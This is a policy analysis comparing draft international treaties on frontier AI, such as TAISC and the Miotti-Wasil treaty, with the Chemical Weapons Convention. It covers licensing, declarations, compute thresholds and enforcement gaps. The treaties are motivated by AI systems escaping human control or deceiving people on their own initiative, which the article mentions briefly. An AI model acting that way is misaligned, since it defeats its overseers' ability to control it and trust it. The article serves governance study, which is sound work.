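# Draft AI treaties that require states to license, declare and prohibit frontier AI development

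## What these draft treaties ask of states, and which texts are compared

Since 2023, researchers and think tanks have published draft international agreements on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models being built at any given time. Their main worries are that developers could lose control of such systems or that someone could use them to cause harm on a very large scale. The drafts differ a good deal in length and in how complete they are as legal texts. Between them, they would require states to let companies do certain development only under license, to report training runs and hardware to an international body, and to ban and punish development past a set limit. No government is known to have adopted any of them.

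Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, give the usual reasons for preferring a treaty to separate national rules. The chips that train AI models come from a global supply chain, so several countries have to help check compliance. Harm from AI crosses borders, and competing states may neglect safety if each has to act alone.

### How a treaty reaches a company

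A treaty is an agreement between states. A state that joins becomes a Party and owes the treaty's duties to the other Parties. AI companies have no duties under the treaty and answer to the law of the countries where they operate. A treaty rule about training AI models therefore changes a company's conduct only once such a country has national implementing law, which is a statute or regulation to the same effect, enforced by the country's own inspectors and courts. In some legal systems a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law at once, but even there prosecutors can rarely convict anyone on the treaty's words alone, because a criminal charge needs a defined offense and penalty.

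The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a good example of the pattern because it also covers an activity largely in private hands. Chemical firms make and trade many of the substances that go into weapons. Article VII(1), reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each Party to adopt the measures needed to carry out its obligations. Each Party must pass penal legislation that prohibits "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids the state to do. It must also extend that legislation to its nationals abroad, so that a chemist cannot escape prosecution by working in a country with laxer laws.

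A paper from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body of the Chemical Weapons Convention, shows how a treaty ban can be turned into domestic law. The Convention's central ban is addressed to states. The paper's model law repeats it almost word for word, but begins "No person shall" and goes on to list developing, producing or stockpiling chemical weapons. The paper also notes that penal legislation may involve either criminal or administrative sanctions, so a Party has some room to decide whether an offender faces prison or a fine from a regulator.

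Article VI covers the much larger volume of lawful chemistry. Parties must ensure that toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes anywhere under their jurisdiction, which, as VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains, means regulating and overseeing the relevant activities. They must also make declarations to the OPCW, first within 30 days of the Convention's entry into force for them and then every year. States file these declarations using information from factories, and OPCW inspectors check whether it is true. Under India's implementing bill, for example, whose statement of purpose is on the legal database Indian Kanoon, a National Authority collects the data, checks it for accuracy and completeness, and coordinates the OPCW's inspections. People engaged in relevant activities must register and face penalties if they do not comply.

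### Three duties and four questions

The AI drafts combine the same elements in different proportions. A license is permission that a developer must hold before it may train or run an AI system. The Convention has a narrow version of this rule. With small exceptions, a laboratory may make the most dangerous listed chemicals only at a facility that its state has approved. A register of firms, as in the Indian bill, is weaker because it lets a government know who is active but not refuse them permission. Some AI drafts give the decision to an international body or foreign inspectors. "Approval" is the better word there, because a state that has to ask outsiders gives up more than one that issues its own licenses.

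A declaration is a report on training runs, chips or facilities that a Party must give to other states or to a treaty body. The duty to prohibit and punish has two parts that drafters can easily separate. The first bars states from some kind of AI development, and the second obliges them to make it an offense for anyone else. Only the second part exposes a company or an engineer to a penalty for a prohibited-development offense, which means breaking national law by developing AI the treaty forbids.

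Four questions bring out how a given text handles these duties.

- Who grants permission, and on what test? The answer includes who has to prove what. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who wrote one of the drafts, want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues set against theirs, looks instead for tests that would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Under the first approach an inconclusive test blocks the model, and under the second it lets the model through. The choice matters because evaluation is an immature science; the UK's AI Security Institute has itself warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.
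- What must a Party declare, to whom and when? A report that arrives before a training run gives others a chance to object. One that arrives a year later is a historical record.
- What does the text forbid? It may be a training run above a certain size, a kind of system, a line of research, or the possession of too many chips in one unmonitored place.
- Who must punish a breach, and how? The weakest answer leaves the matter to each Party's discretion. The Convention's answer is firmer, with penal legislation, for companies as well as people, that follows nationals abroad.

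### Training computation as the trigger

The draft AI treaties mostly regulate AI development by the amount of computation it uses. Chemical weapons law instead regulates chemicals by their purpose, so the same chemical is lawful in a dye factory but unlawful in a shell.

A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine how it behaves. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures the total work, not the speed. The totals are large enough to be written as powers of ten, and 10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ of them, and a thousand such chips would need under twelve days. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International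 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Drafters choose this measure partly because more training computation tends to produce a more capable model, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and more capability can bring more risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues draw on, therefore describe a computation threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out the models worth a closer look. The measure is also practical. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a concentrated supply chain, and governments can find and count chips far more easily than ideas. A limit in FLOP also suits a criminal statute, since a developer can work out before it starts whether a planned run would break the law.

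The EU and the US had already set thresholds for training compute before most of the drafts appeared. The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in its "systemic risk" class, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶. The draft treaties generally set lower thresholds, some at a small fraction of those figures.

Limits on computation face serious objections. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, has argued that computation is a poor stand-in for risk because scaling laws are observations about past models. Better algorithms also get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed limit permits stronger models every year. Drafters provide for revision but disagree about how often it should happen. Miotti and Wasil would have the Parties meet at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler think a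 review every couple of months may be necessary. Which operations count is also unsettled. Developers improve models after the main training run, and some systems give better answers by computing for longer when a user asks a question, so a limit on the main run alone would miss part of what makes a model powerful.

The alternatives to FLOP also have problems. Parameter count rises with computation but is harder to monitor, training data quality has no standard measure, and a model's abilities are hard to predict before it is built. Most drafts still use FLOP largely because limits based on the other measures would be harder to enforce. Because FLOP is a rough proxy, it does less damage as a trigger for inspection than as the whole definition of a banned system.

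### The texts

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed most of the early proposals. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues suggested that an international body certify whole jurisdictions on how well they regulate AI. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would allow only a joint international laboratory to train AI above one limit, and would forbid all training above a higher limit. Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, that would build advanced AI for its member states. Miotti and Wasil took up the idea in a policy paper before they published their Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence.

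Two outlines followed in 2024. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, which describes risk levels in words instead of using a FLOP count, and Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport wrote *A Narrow Path*. In 2025 Scholefield and colleagues proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in California, then drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the US and China. A 2026 British bill on superintelligence is included as a domestic example.

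An article text consists of numbered treaty articles, so a lawyer can check it clause by clause for gaps. An outline describes what a treaty should contain, and if it omits a point, its drafters may only have left that point for later.

| Date | Text | Form |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Trager and colleagues, jurisdictional certification | Outline |
| October 2023 | Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, MAGIC | Outline |
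| 2023 | Bilge, Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | Outline |
| November 2023 | Miotti and Wasil, Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence | Article text |
| 2024 | Cass-Beggs and colleagues, Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | Outline |
| 2024 | Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport, *A Narrow Path* | Outline |
| March 2025 | Scholefield and colleagues, Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Outline |
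| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues, the MIRI agreement | Article text, with commentary |
| 2026 | British superintelligence bill | Domestic bill |

### "Shall", "undertakes to" and "will negotiate"

What each article requires depends heavily on its verbs. "Shall" is the ordinary treaty word for a duty, and a Party that doesn't do what it "shall" do is in breach. "Undertakes to" is also binding, though it sounds softer. The central ban of the Chemical Weapons Convention uses it ("undertakes never under any circumstances"), and the International Court of Justice held in a 2007 case on the Genocide Convention that to undertake something is to accept an obligation. The action a state commits to usually matters more than which of these two verbs introduces it. A state that undertakes to cooperate, or to prevent something, has promised an effort, and others can argue for years about whether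 it tried hard enough. If a state "shall" enact penal legislation, others can check whether it has passed the law.

"Will negotiate" is weaker, because diplomats often use "will" in documents that they do not intend to be binding. Even in a binding treaty, a promise to negotiate ordinarily obliges the Parties to talk in good faith but leaves them free to disagree. The Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, undertake to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that they must also conclude those negotiations, yet the nuclear-armed states still have their arsenals. An AI treaty in which the Parties merely "will negotiate" a limit on training does not yet contain a limit.

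### Where governments stand

By the start of December 2026, governments had made only much weaker commitments than these, and no state appeared to have tabled a treaty that would require licenses, declarations or a ban. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is not a law and sets up no common government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. (The US administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the phrase has a different meaning in the drafts.) The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI. In November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted the US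 Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, describing a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents and an exchange of best practices for testing models before release. Neither the accord nor the dialogue limits development, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Other governments have gone further in their statements. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders asked UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Nine governments, not including the United States or China, signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) in November. On 30 November, Britain announced that it would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027, with guardrails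 on control and transparency but no treaty text (Prime Minister's Office 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, came closest to proposing a treaty. He told the UN General Assembly in September that states should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, and added that it was "too late to call for a halt" (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

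## Two early drafts of 2023

In 2023, students and campaigners were drafting treaties on frontier AI before governments had discussed one. One anonymous draft, which proposes a moratorium, limits AI by model size. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) limits it by training computation, as do most later drafts.

### A moratorium text with no established author

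A draft treaty on "large-scale AI research and development" circulates as a copy on Scribd, where anyone can upload documents. Nobody has established who wrote it. The best lead is *Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium of large-scale AI capabilities* (2023), in which Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian association of people worried about AI, invited students of law, philosophy and related subjects to write a treaty of at most ten pages. The brief took its ideas from "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", an essay the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had published in *Time* a month earlier. Entries were to close down large clusters of AI chips, cap models at 500 million parameters, keep quantum computers out of all AI work and have states criminalize the most advanced AI.

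Several clauses of the Scribd draft, including the cap, the quantum computing ban and the criminal clause, match the competition brief almost word for word, which suggests that the draft was a competition entry. The shared wording doesn't identify which entry, because all 43 entries the Campaign for AI Safety received were written to the same brief. The draft could also be a later adaptation of an entry, since the organizers put the entries online and waived the copyright.

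Article 6 obliges states to criminalize the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed them. States must also criminalize aiding such development. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes a similarly firm duty.

That law would be hard to write. Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI, and a court would need a definition that a developer could have understood in advance. The legislature would also have to say when the crime begins. If only a finished AGI counts, prosecutors could act only after the event the treaty is meant to prevent. If attempts count, guilt would depend largely on intention. OpenAI has long named AGI as its goal, so a prosecutor could treat its ordinary research as an attempt, while a rival that avoided the word might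 do the same work with less legal risk. Aiding raises a similar problem. A chip supplier or a data-center landlord helps every customer, and in most criminal systems its guilt would depend partly on whether it knew what the accused customer was building.

The cap is a much clearer limit, but Article 6 criminalizes developing AGI or ASI, and a model of 600 million parameters is neither. A state could enact the Article 6 offense and still have no criminal penalty for breaking the cap.

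Article 7 lets the draft's oversight body request reports and carry out inspections. Requests work well enough when the body already suspects someone, but they are less useful for finding unknown developers, which is the main reason for regular declarations.

The brief also specified how such a treaty should end, and the Scribd draft follows it closely on this too. The ban cannot expire until there is universal agreement that large-scale development is safe and ethical to resume. Read literally, that gives every state a veto over lifting the ban, including states with no AI industry to lose. The veto guards against a few powerful countries declaring the danger over, but it may also discourage those countries from joining.

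### What a cap of 500 million parameters would have banned

The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator, had 1.5 billion parameters, three times the cap, so the draft would have banned it. By 2023 that model was well behind the frontier. GPT-3, GPT-2's 2020 successor, had 175 billion parameters, or 350 times the cap.

The draft bans using such models as well as training them, which makes the cap much harder to enforce. In November 2019, OpenAI had released the largest GPT-2 for anyone to download, so each Party would have had to stop people from running copies they already had. At the common two bytes per parameter, a model right at the cap takes up one gigabyte and fits on a phone, and officials would have had to look for such files on ordinary computers.

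A parameter cap has some advantages. A developer chooses the number of parameters before training starts and knows it exactly, so it can easily tell whether its plan is legal. The cap also avoids the argument over which operations count toward a computation limit. The competition brief closed one loophole by applying the cap to "combinations of models", since a developer could otherwise assemble a large system from several models of 499 million parameters each. But it is hard to say where a combination ends when programs routinely exchange data.

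The larger weakness is that the number of parameters does not measure how much training a model has had. For language models, a common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, where a token is a word or part of one. The table applies this rule to three hypothetical models and compares the cap with TAISC's limit for companies, 10²³ FLOP.

| Invented model | Parameters | Training text | Computation | 500 million cap | 10²³ FLOP limit |
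|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained for a very long time | 400 million | 50 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | Allowed | Over the limit |
| GPT-2's size, trained briefly | 1.5 billion | 10 billion tokens | 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Banned | Allowed |
| Large | 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Over the limit |

The cap permits the first model and bans the second, even though the first takes about 1,300 times as much computation. This example is extreme, because a small model gains less and less from additional text and developers normally increase parameters and training text together. The two measures therefore usually agree about the largest models. They disagree most about small ones, where the cap is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

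Outsiders can also check computation more easily than parameter counts. Counting parameters requires access to the model or trust in the developer's word. But if an inspector knows that a company rented a thousand chips for a week, and that each performs at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the company cannot have used more than about 6 × 10²³ FLOP on them. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals that would have chip makers report sales and cloud companies report how much computation each customer uses. Authorities could supplement those reports with satellite images, electricity records and customs data.

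Some campaigners still include parameter counts in their proposals. PauseAI, a protest movement, uses them in its threshold, along with 10²⁵ FLOP and whether developers expect a model to outperform GPT-4. It admits that the last criterion may be hard to enforce.

### The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation

Bilge, TAISC's lead author, was a British forecaster and a master's student in mathematics at the University of Bergen. PR Newswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), a press release from his own campaign, calls TAISC a "first attempt" at a concrete blueprint for an AI safety treaty. This overstates its novelty, since Campaign for AI Safety (2023) had posted the student drafts online by early August.

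Scholefield and colleagues give TAISC's two limits on training computation. Companies may not train models above 10²³ FLOP, where the international Joint AI Safety Laboratory takes over, and the laboratory itself must stop at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The higher limit is a ban threshold, the amount of computation above which a draft forbids all training.

The company limit is strict: the thousand chips in the earlier example would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 28 hours, but would need more than nine months to reach the laboratory's limit. TAISC would have barred a company from training GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but not the largest GPT-2, which was well below the limit. DeepSeek-R1, on the estimate by Scher and his co-authors, is some 40 times over the company limit but within the laboratory's. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model when Bilge was writing, at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just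 under the laboratory's limit, so the laboratory could have trained a model of about that size but not one much larger.

TAISC is simpler than a licensing system because companies cannot apply for permission to train above 10²³ FLOP, whatever evidence of safety they have. This avoids relying on immature evaluations, but it treats careful developers the same as reckless ones. Some other proposals are less strict. The convention outlined by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, for example, would also prohibit the riskiest development, but only until adequate ways of controlling it exist.

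The case for a joint laboratory is that if no company or country is allowed to train large models alone, none has to cut corners for fear that a rival will get there first. The laboratory would also study safety and what Bilge calls "the alignment problem", the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Akash Wasil and colleagues, in work that Scholefield and colleagues cite, add that a treaty body with interesting research to offer may find it easier to recruit the technical staff it needs.

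Scholefield and colleagues nevertheless give no such exemption to an international institute in their own treaty, and they name TAISC among the proposals they depart from. Shared ownership does little about some dangers, since a laboratory owned by many governments could lose control of a model just as a company could, and would be an obvious target for spies. TAISC's upper limit reduces these risks, but much development would still take place between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

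TAISC would create an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission to enforce the treaty. The campaign's press release compares such a commission to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check states' declarations about their nuclear material. The IAEA cannot fine or prosecute anyone. When it finds a serious breach, its board reports the state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. A commission with the same powers could expose a state that let a company train above the limit, but stopping the company would still be up to that state.

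Scholefield and colleagues describe no reporting schedule or criminal offense in TAISC. The IAEA comparison implies that states would declare something, most likely large data centers and training runs, because inspectors need a list to check against. The anonymous moratorium draft goes further on penalties, explicitly requiring states to create criminal offenses.

### The open letter

Bilge also led an open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, which the campaign released on 30 October 2023, two days before the first global AI safety summit opened in Britain. It called for a treaty based on limits on training computation, a joint safety laboratory modeled on CERN (the European particle physics center), a commission to monitor compliance, and "safe APIs". An API (application programming interface) lets outsiders send requests to a model that stays on its owner's computers. Safe APIs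 are meant to give countries access to capable models within safe limits, so that they have less reason to build their own.

The letter also calls for a procedure to lower the computation limits over time, to offset better algorithms. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, for example, a developer could get the same performance from an eighth of the computation after three years. A limit of 10²³ FLOP would then have to fall to about 1.25 × 10²² to cap performance at the same level. Falling limits would steadily bring smaller developers under the treaty, and they would need warning before a planned run became illegal.

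The prominent signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Yi Zeng, a Chinese specialist in AI governance who had briefed the UN Security Council; and Luke Muehlhauser, a board member of the AI company Anthropic. Their signatures show support for the idea of a treaty more than for TAISC. The letter gives no figures and does not reserve large models for the joint laboratory, so someone could sincerely sign it and still reject Bilge's limits. In the PR Newswire release, Bengio says that companies building systems above some level of computation "should be demonstrably safe". That describes a license that a company could earn by proving its systems safe, which it could not do under TAISC.

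Geoffrey Odlum, a former American diplomat who had worked on nuclear treaties, argued in the same release that the plan was feasible and lacked only political will. His examples of enforceable and verifiable treaties were the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. The first two have international inspectors, but the third has none because talks on adding a verification system collapsed in 2001. States still argue about how to detect violations of it. The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward precedent for AI because the equipment used to grow dangerous germs has many innocent uses, as do AI chips.

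The campaigners also asked the summit to set up a working group to draft a treaty blueprint. Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but did not set up the group. TAISC had more influence on other drafters. Within weeks, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil used some of its principles in their own treaty, proposed in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

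## The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence (2023)

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published their fourteen-article draft treaty in November 2023. Like TAISC, it sets two limits on training computation, but it would let companies train models between those limits under regulation.

Both authors worked at ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. A month before the treaty, Miotti and Wasil (2023) had set out the policy behind it in *Taking control*, written for the British AI safety summit. They wanted states to receive a treaty text at a second summit within six months, and most major AI powers to sign within a year. The second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced voluntary commitments by AI companies, an approach Miotti and Wasil had already dismissed as inadequate.

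### The ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

Article II(1) requires each Party to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold, initially set at 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban also covers military systems.

The ban on possession and use covers models that already exist, as the anonymous moratorium draft's ban on use did. GPT-4 was about twenty times over the limit, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released. They think it is not feasible to stop people from using the openly released models, but Miotti and Wasil's text would require every Party to try.

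Miotti and Wasil explained the figure in *Taking control*. They estimated that ChatGPT was trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP and argued that AI already matched people on demanding tests (GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam). They added that several experts expected AGI within a few years and that most AI development needed far less computation. They also cited a 1998 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec of when computers would match the brain's processing power. Moravec's work gives little support for a specific limit, because he estimated the brain's processing speed, while a training limit applies to total computation. The other reasons support a limit near the 2023 frontier, but they would support 3 × 10²³ FLOP about as well. Miotti and Wasil treated the figure as a starting point that an international body would revise.

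### Safeguards above 10²¹ FLOP

Article II(2) covers systems between a lower Danger Threshold, initially 10²¹ FLOP, and the Moratorium Threshold. Each Party must require anyone who develops or uses one to show that they are following "appropriate regulations and safeguards". The word "license" does not appear, but the requirement works like one, because it implies an official whom developers must satisfy in order to go ahead. The policy paper explicitly allows a company to build above the Danger Threshold only if it first convinces a regulator that the risk of extinction is acceptably low.

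The article itself is looser. It does not specify when a developer must prove compliance, so a Party could let companies train first and review their paperwork a year later. Compliance is also easier to prove than safety, and a company that follows all the rules meets its obligation even if the rules are poor.

The treaty leaves the choice of safeguards to each Party but gives examples. These include information security requirements, which protect a trained model from theft, and third-party auditing, which gives outsiders access to the developer's work. Another example is predicting dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack, but nobody can yet do this with confidence before a model is trained.

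Another example, probabilistic risk assessment, comes from nuclear engineering. Engineers estimate how often each part of a plant fails, combine the estimates, and compare the result with a limit. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer its neighbors face from other causes. Miotti and Wasil describe the goal as a 0.1% chance of raising cancer risk, which is a different quantity. The method works for reactors because engineers have decades of data on pumps and valves, but no comparable record exists of AI systems escaping human control.

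Miotti and Wasil would ideally require more. A developer might have to show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that breaking its safety restrictions would cost an attacker more than $100,000. They concede that AI experts do not know how to show this. A regulator who insisted on such proof would have to refuse every developer, and the Danger Threshold would become a second moratorium, with a limit a thousand times lower than the official one. The treaty's vaguer wording avoids that but lets a lenient government accept almost anything.

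### What 10²¹ FLOP amounts to

The Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP is the lowest of the figures that Scholefield and colleagues collected from early proposals, and a hundred times below TAISC's limit for companies. In their policy paper, Miotti and Wasil defend the moratorium figure at some length but do not give a number for this lower threshold.

A small cluster is enough to reach it. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a figure the MIRI agreement also uses. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second, so they need about 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and about 17.5 hours for 10²¹.

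Real training runs are slower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the largest AI machines, assumes that chips achieve 40% of their top speed, so the sixteen chips would take about 44 hours. Buying them would cost around $500,000, but renting them for the run at $3 per chip per hour, a plausible price, would cost about $2,100. A graduate student could therefore afford to cross the Danger Threshold. Scher and colleagues set their oversight threshold ten times higher, at 10²² FLOP, partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

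More recent models by smaller developers also fall in the regulated range. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model trained with 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, on at most 512 chips at a time. *Thomson* (2026) describes two models trained with 1.6 × 10²³ and 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Both papers point out that their models are far below 10²⁵ FLOP, where the EU's stricter rules begin. Under this treaty all three models would need safeguards, and the largest would be at 460 times the threshold.

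The duty also applies to users. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Meta trained the smallest version, which has 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. That comes to about 8 × 10²² FLOP by the six-operations rule. This version runs on a good laptop. Everyone who ran it would have had to give their government evidence of safeguards, and few governments could have read all of that evidence.

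### Counting the operations

Article I defines FLOP as single-precision operations, which use 32-bit numbers. By 2023 developers did most of their training arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, and some have since moved to 8 bits. The treaty has no rule for converting these shorter operations into 32-bit ones. One could count each as a full FLOP, count it in proportion to its length, or leave it out because it does not meet the definition.

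Whether a run is legal can depend on this choice. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit arithmetic, and Scher and colleagues put the training run at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For simplicity, the table treats the whole run as 8-bit.

| Run | Every operation counts as one | In proportion to length | Only 32-bit operations count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen H100s for 24 hours at full speed, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10²¹, needs safeguards | 6.8 × 10²⁰, unregulated | Near zero, unregulated |
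| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 3 × 10²⁴, banned | 7.5 × 10²³, needs safeguards | Near zero, unregulated |

The interpretation in the last column would leave the treaty without effect. States would probably reject it, since international law requires them to interpret treaties in light of their purpose. A criminal court might be more willing to accept it if a national law had copied the definition, because most legal systems resolve doubts about an offense in favor of the accused.

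The definition would also mislead inspectors. An H100 performs only about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, roughly a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. An inspector who applied the treaty's definition literally would calculate that sixteen chips need almost eleven days to reach the Danger Threshold, when they can do the work in 17.5 hours using 16-bit operations. Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw number of operations, so a developer gains nothing by switching to shorter numbers.

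Even with the number format settled, the total depends on the calculation method. *Thomson* multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Its figure for the larger model uses shares measured on the smaller one. Assuming a flat 30% instead would have given less than half that figure. A treaty limit needs a prescribed method, or developers will choose the one that suits them.

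The thresholds are also open to dispute because they refer to the computation "required to develop" a system. A developer who used 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP might argue that a more careful team would have required less. Article I also defines "compute" to include the processing power used to run AI as well as to train it. The word "develop" suggests that running a finished model does not count toward the limit, but the definition could be read to mean that it does, in which case a popular model could become illegal because too many people had used it.

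### Human-level AI at any size

Under Article II(4), each Party undertakes to prohibit the development and use of human-level AI, ASI and "other forms of highly dangerous" systems, however little computation they need. This addresses the main weakness of the computation thresholds, which would not cover AGI if someone found a way to build it with 10²⁰ FLOP.

As with the anonymous draft's AGI offense, the drawback is uncertainty about what the treaty forbids. The treaty defines AGI as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks and is not confined to a narrow field. It does not specify which humans, how many tasks, or who decides. Given the exam results that Miotti and Wasil cite, a prosecutor could have argued in 2023 that GPT-4 already qualified, and OpenAI could have answered that exams are a narrow kind of task. The treaty does not define "highly dangerous,"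 although Article I describes "dangerous" systems as including any that pose severe global or national security risks. Each government would have to decide for itself which systems the treaty covers.

Article II(4) also fits badly with the treaty's procedure for lifting the moratorium. Article VI would let a future agency lift the Moratorium Threshold once it has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and ASI safely, but Article II(4) has no exception and would still apply. The Parties would have to amend the treaty as well. Because the treaty contains no amendment procedure, they would have to rely on the general law of treaties and would need one another's agreement.

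### What Parties must report

Article II(5) obliges each Party to monitor AI development, investigate credible threats, and report to the UN Security Council anyone it suspects of building or using highly dangerous AI. A government would sometimes have to report its own companies. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, could each veto action by the Council. The reporting duty depends on how dangerous the AI is, not on training compute, so a company that trained an unremarkable model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break the ban without clearly triggering a report.

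Article VIII would set up a hotline between national leaders and a similar channel for civilian developers, who would have to share evidence of dangerous development and suspected breaches. Parties would also have to protect whistleblowers.

Under Article V(2), the declaration clause, each Party undertakes to report the amount and locations of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to "relevant international authorities". Soon after Wasil posted the text online, a reader objected that it does not define "large concentrations". The treaty does define "advanced hardware", but the definition excludes very little because it covers any chip that can be used to build a system above the Danger Threshold. At full speed, a single H100 could reach 10²¹ FLOP in about twelve days, and a top gaming card of the time could do so in under five months.

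The "relevant international authorities" did not exist in 2023 and still do not. In Article VI, the Parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create an agency that would verify compliance, and they make a similar promise about a protocol for independent evaluators. If the negotiations were slow, a Party could have a complete list of its data centers but no agency to send it to. The treaty sets no date for the first declaration and no interval for updates.

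Without good declarations, outsiders would have to find the hardware themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A thousand H100s could pass the Moratorium Threshold in about twelve days, so even a breach of the outright ban could escape satellites. The paper also finds that as the limit falls, governments can still track newly made chips and control declared sites, but finding hidden chips becomes intractable. Miotti and Wasil's treaty does not require states to track new chips.

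### Enforcement, deadlines and review

The treaty does not require Parties to make violations a crime. Article II requires them to prohibit certain activities, and Article V(1) requires them to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty. A Party could make banned training a crime, fine the company, or cut off its electricity, and each might count as appropriate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, requires its parties to enact penal legislation and apply it to their nationals abroad. Under this treaty, an engineer from a Party could run a banned training job in a country outside the treaty, and her own government would not have to punish her.

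No article sets a deadline for passing national law either. The treaty enters into force 60 days after a second state ratifies it, and for states that join later, it takes effect 30 days after they join. The duties apply from then on, so a careful government would pass its law before ratifying, but another could join, spend years drafting a bill, and say that it was taking appropriate measures.

Miotti and Wasil focus more on stopping a dangerous run than on punishing it afterward. Article IV requires each Party to develop and regularly test emergency plans for halting training before or immediately after a run crosses the Moratorium Threshold, or for withdrawing a model from its users. They suggested in their policy paper that a government might practice by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The duty is concrete and other states could observe compliance, but the plans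 only work on a run the government knows about.

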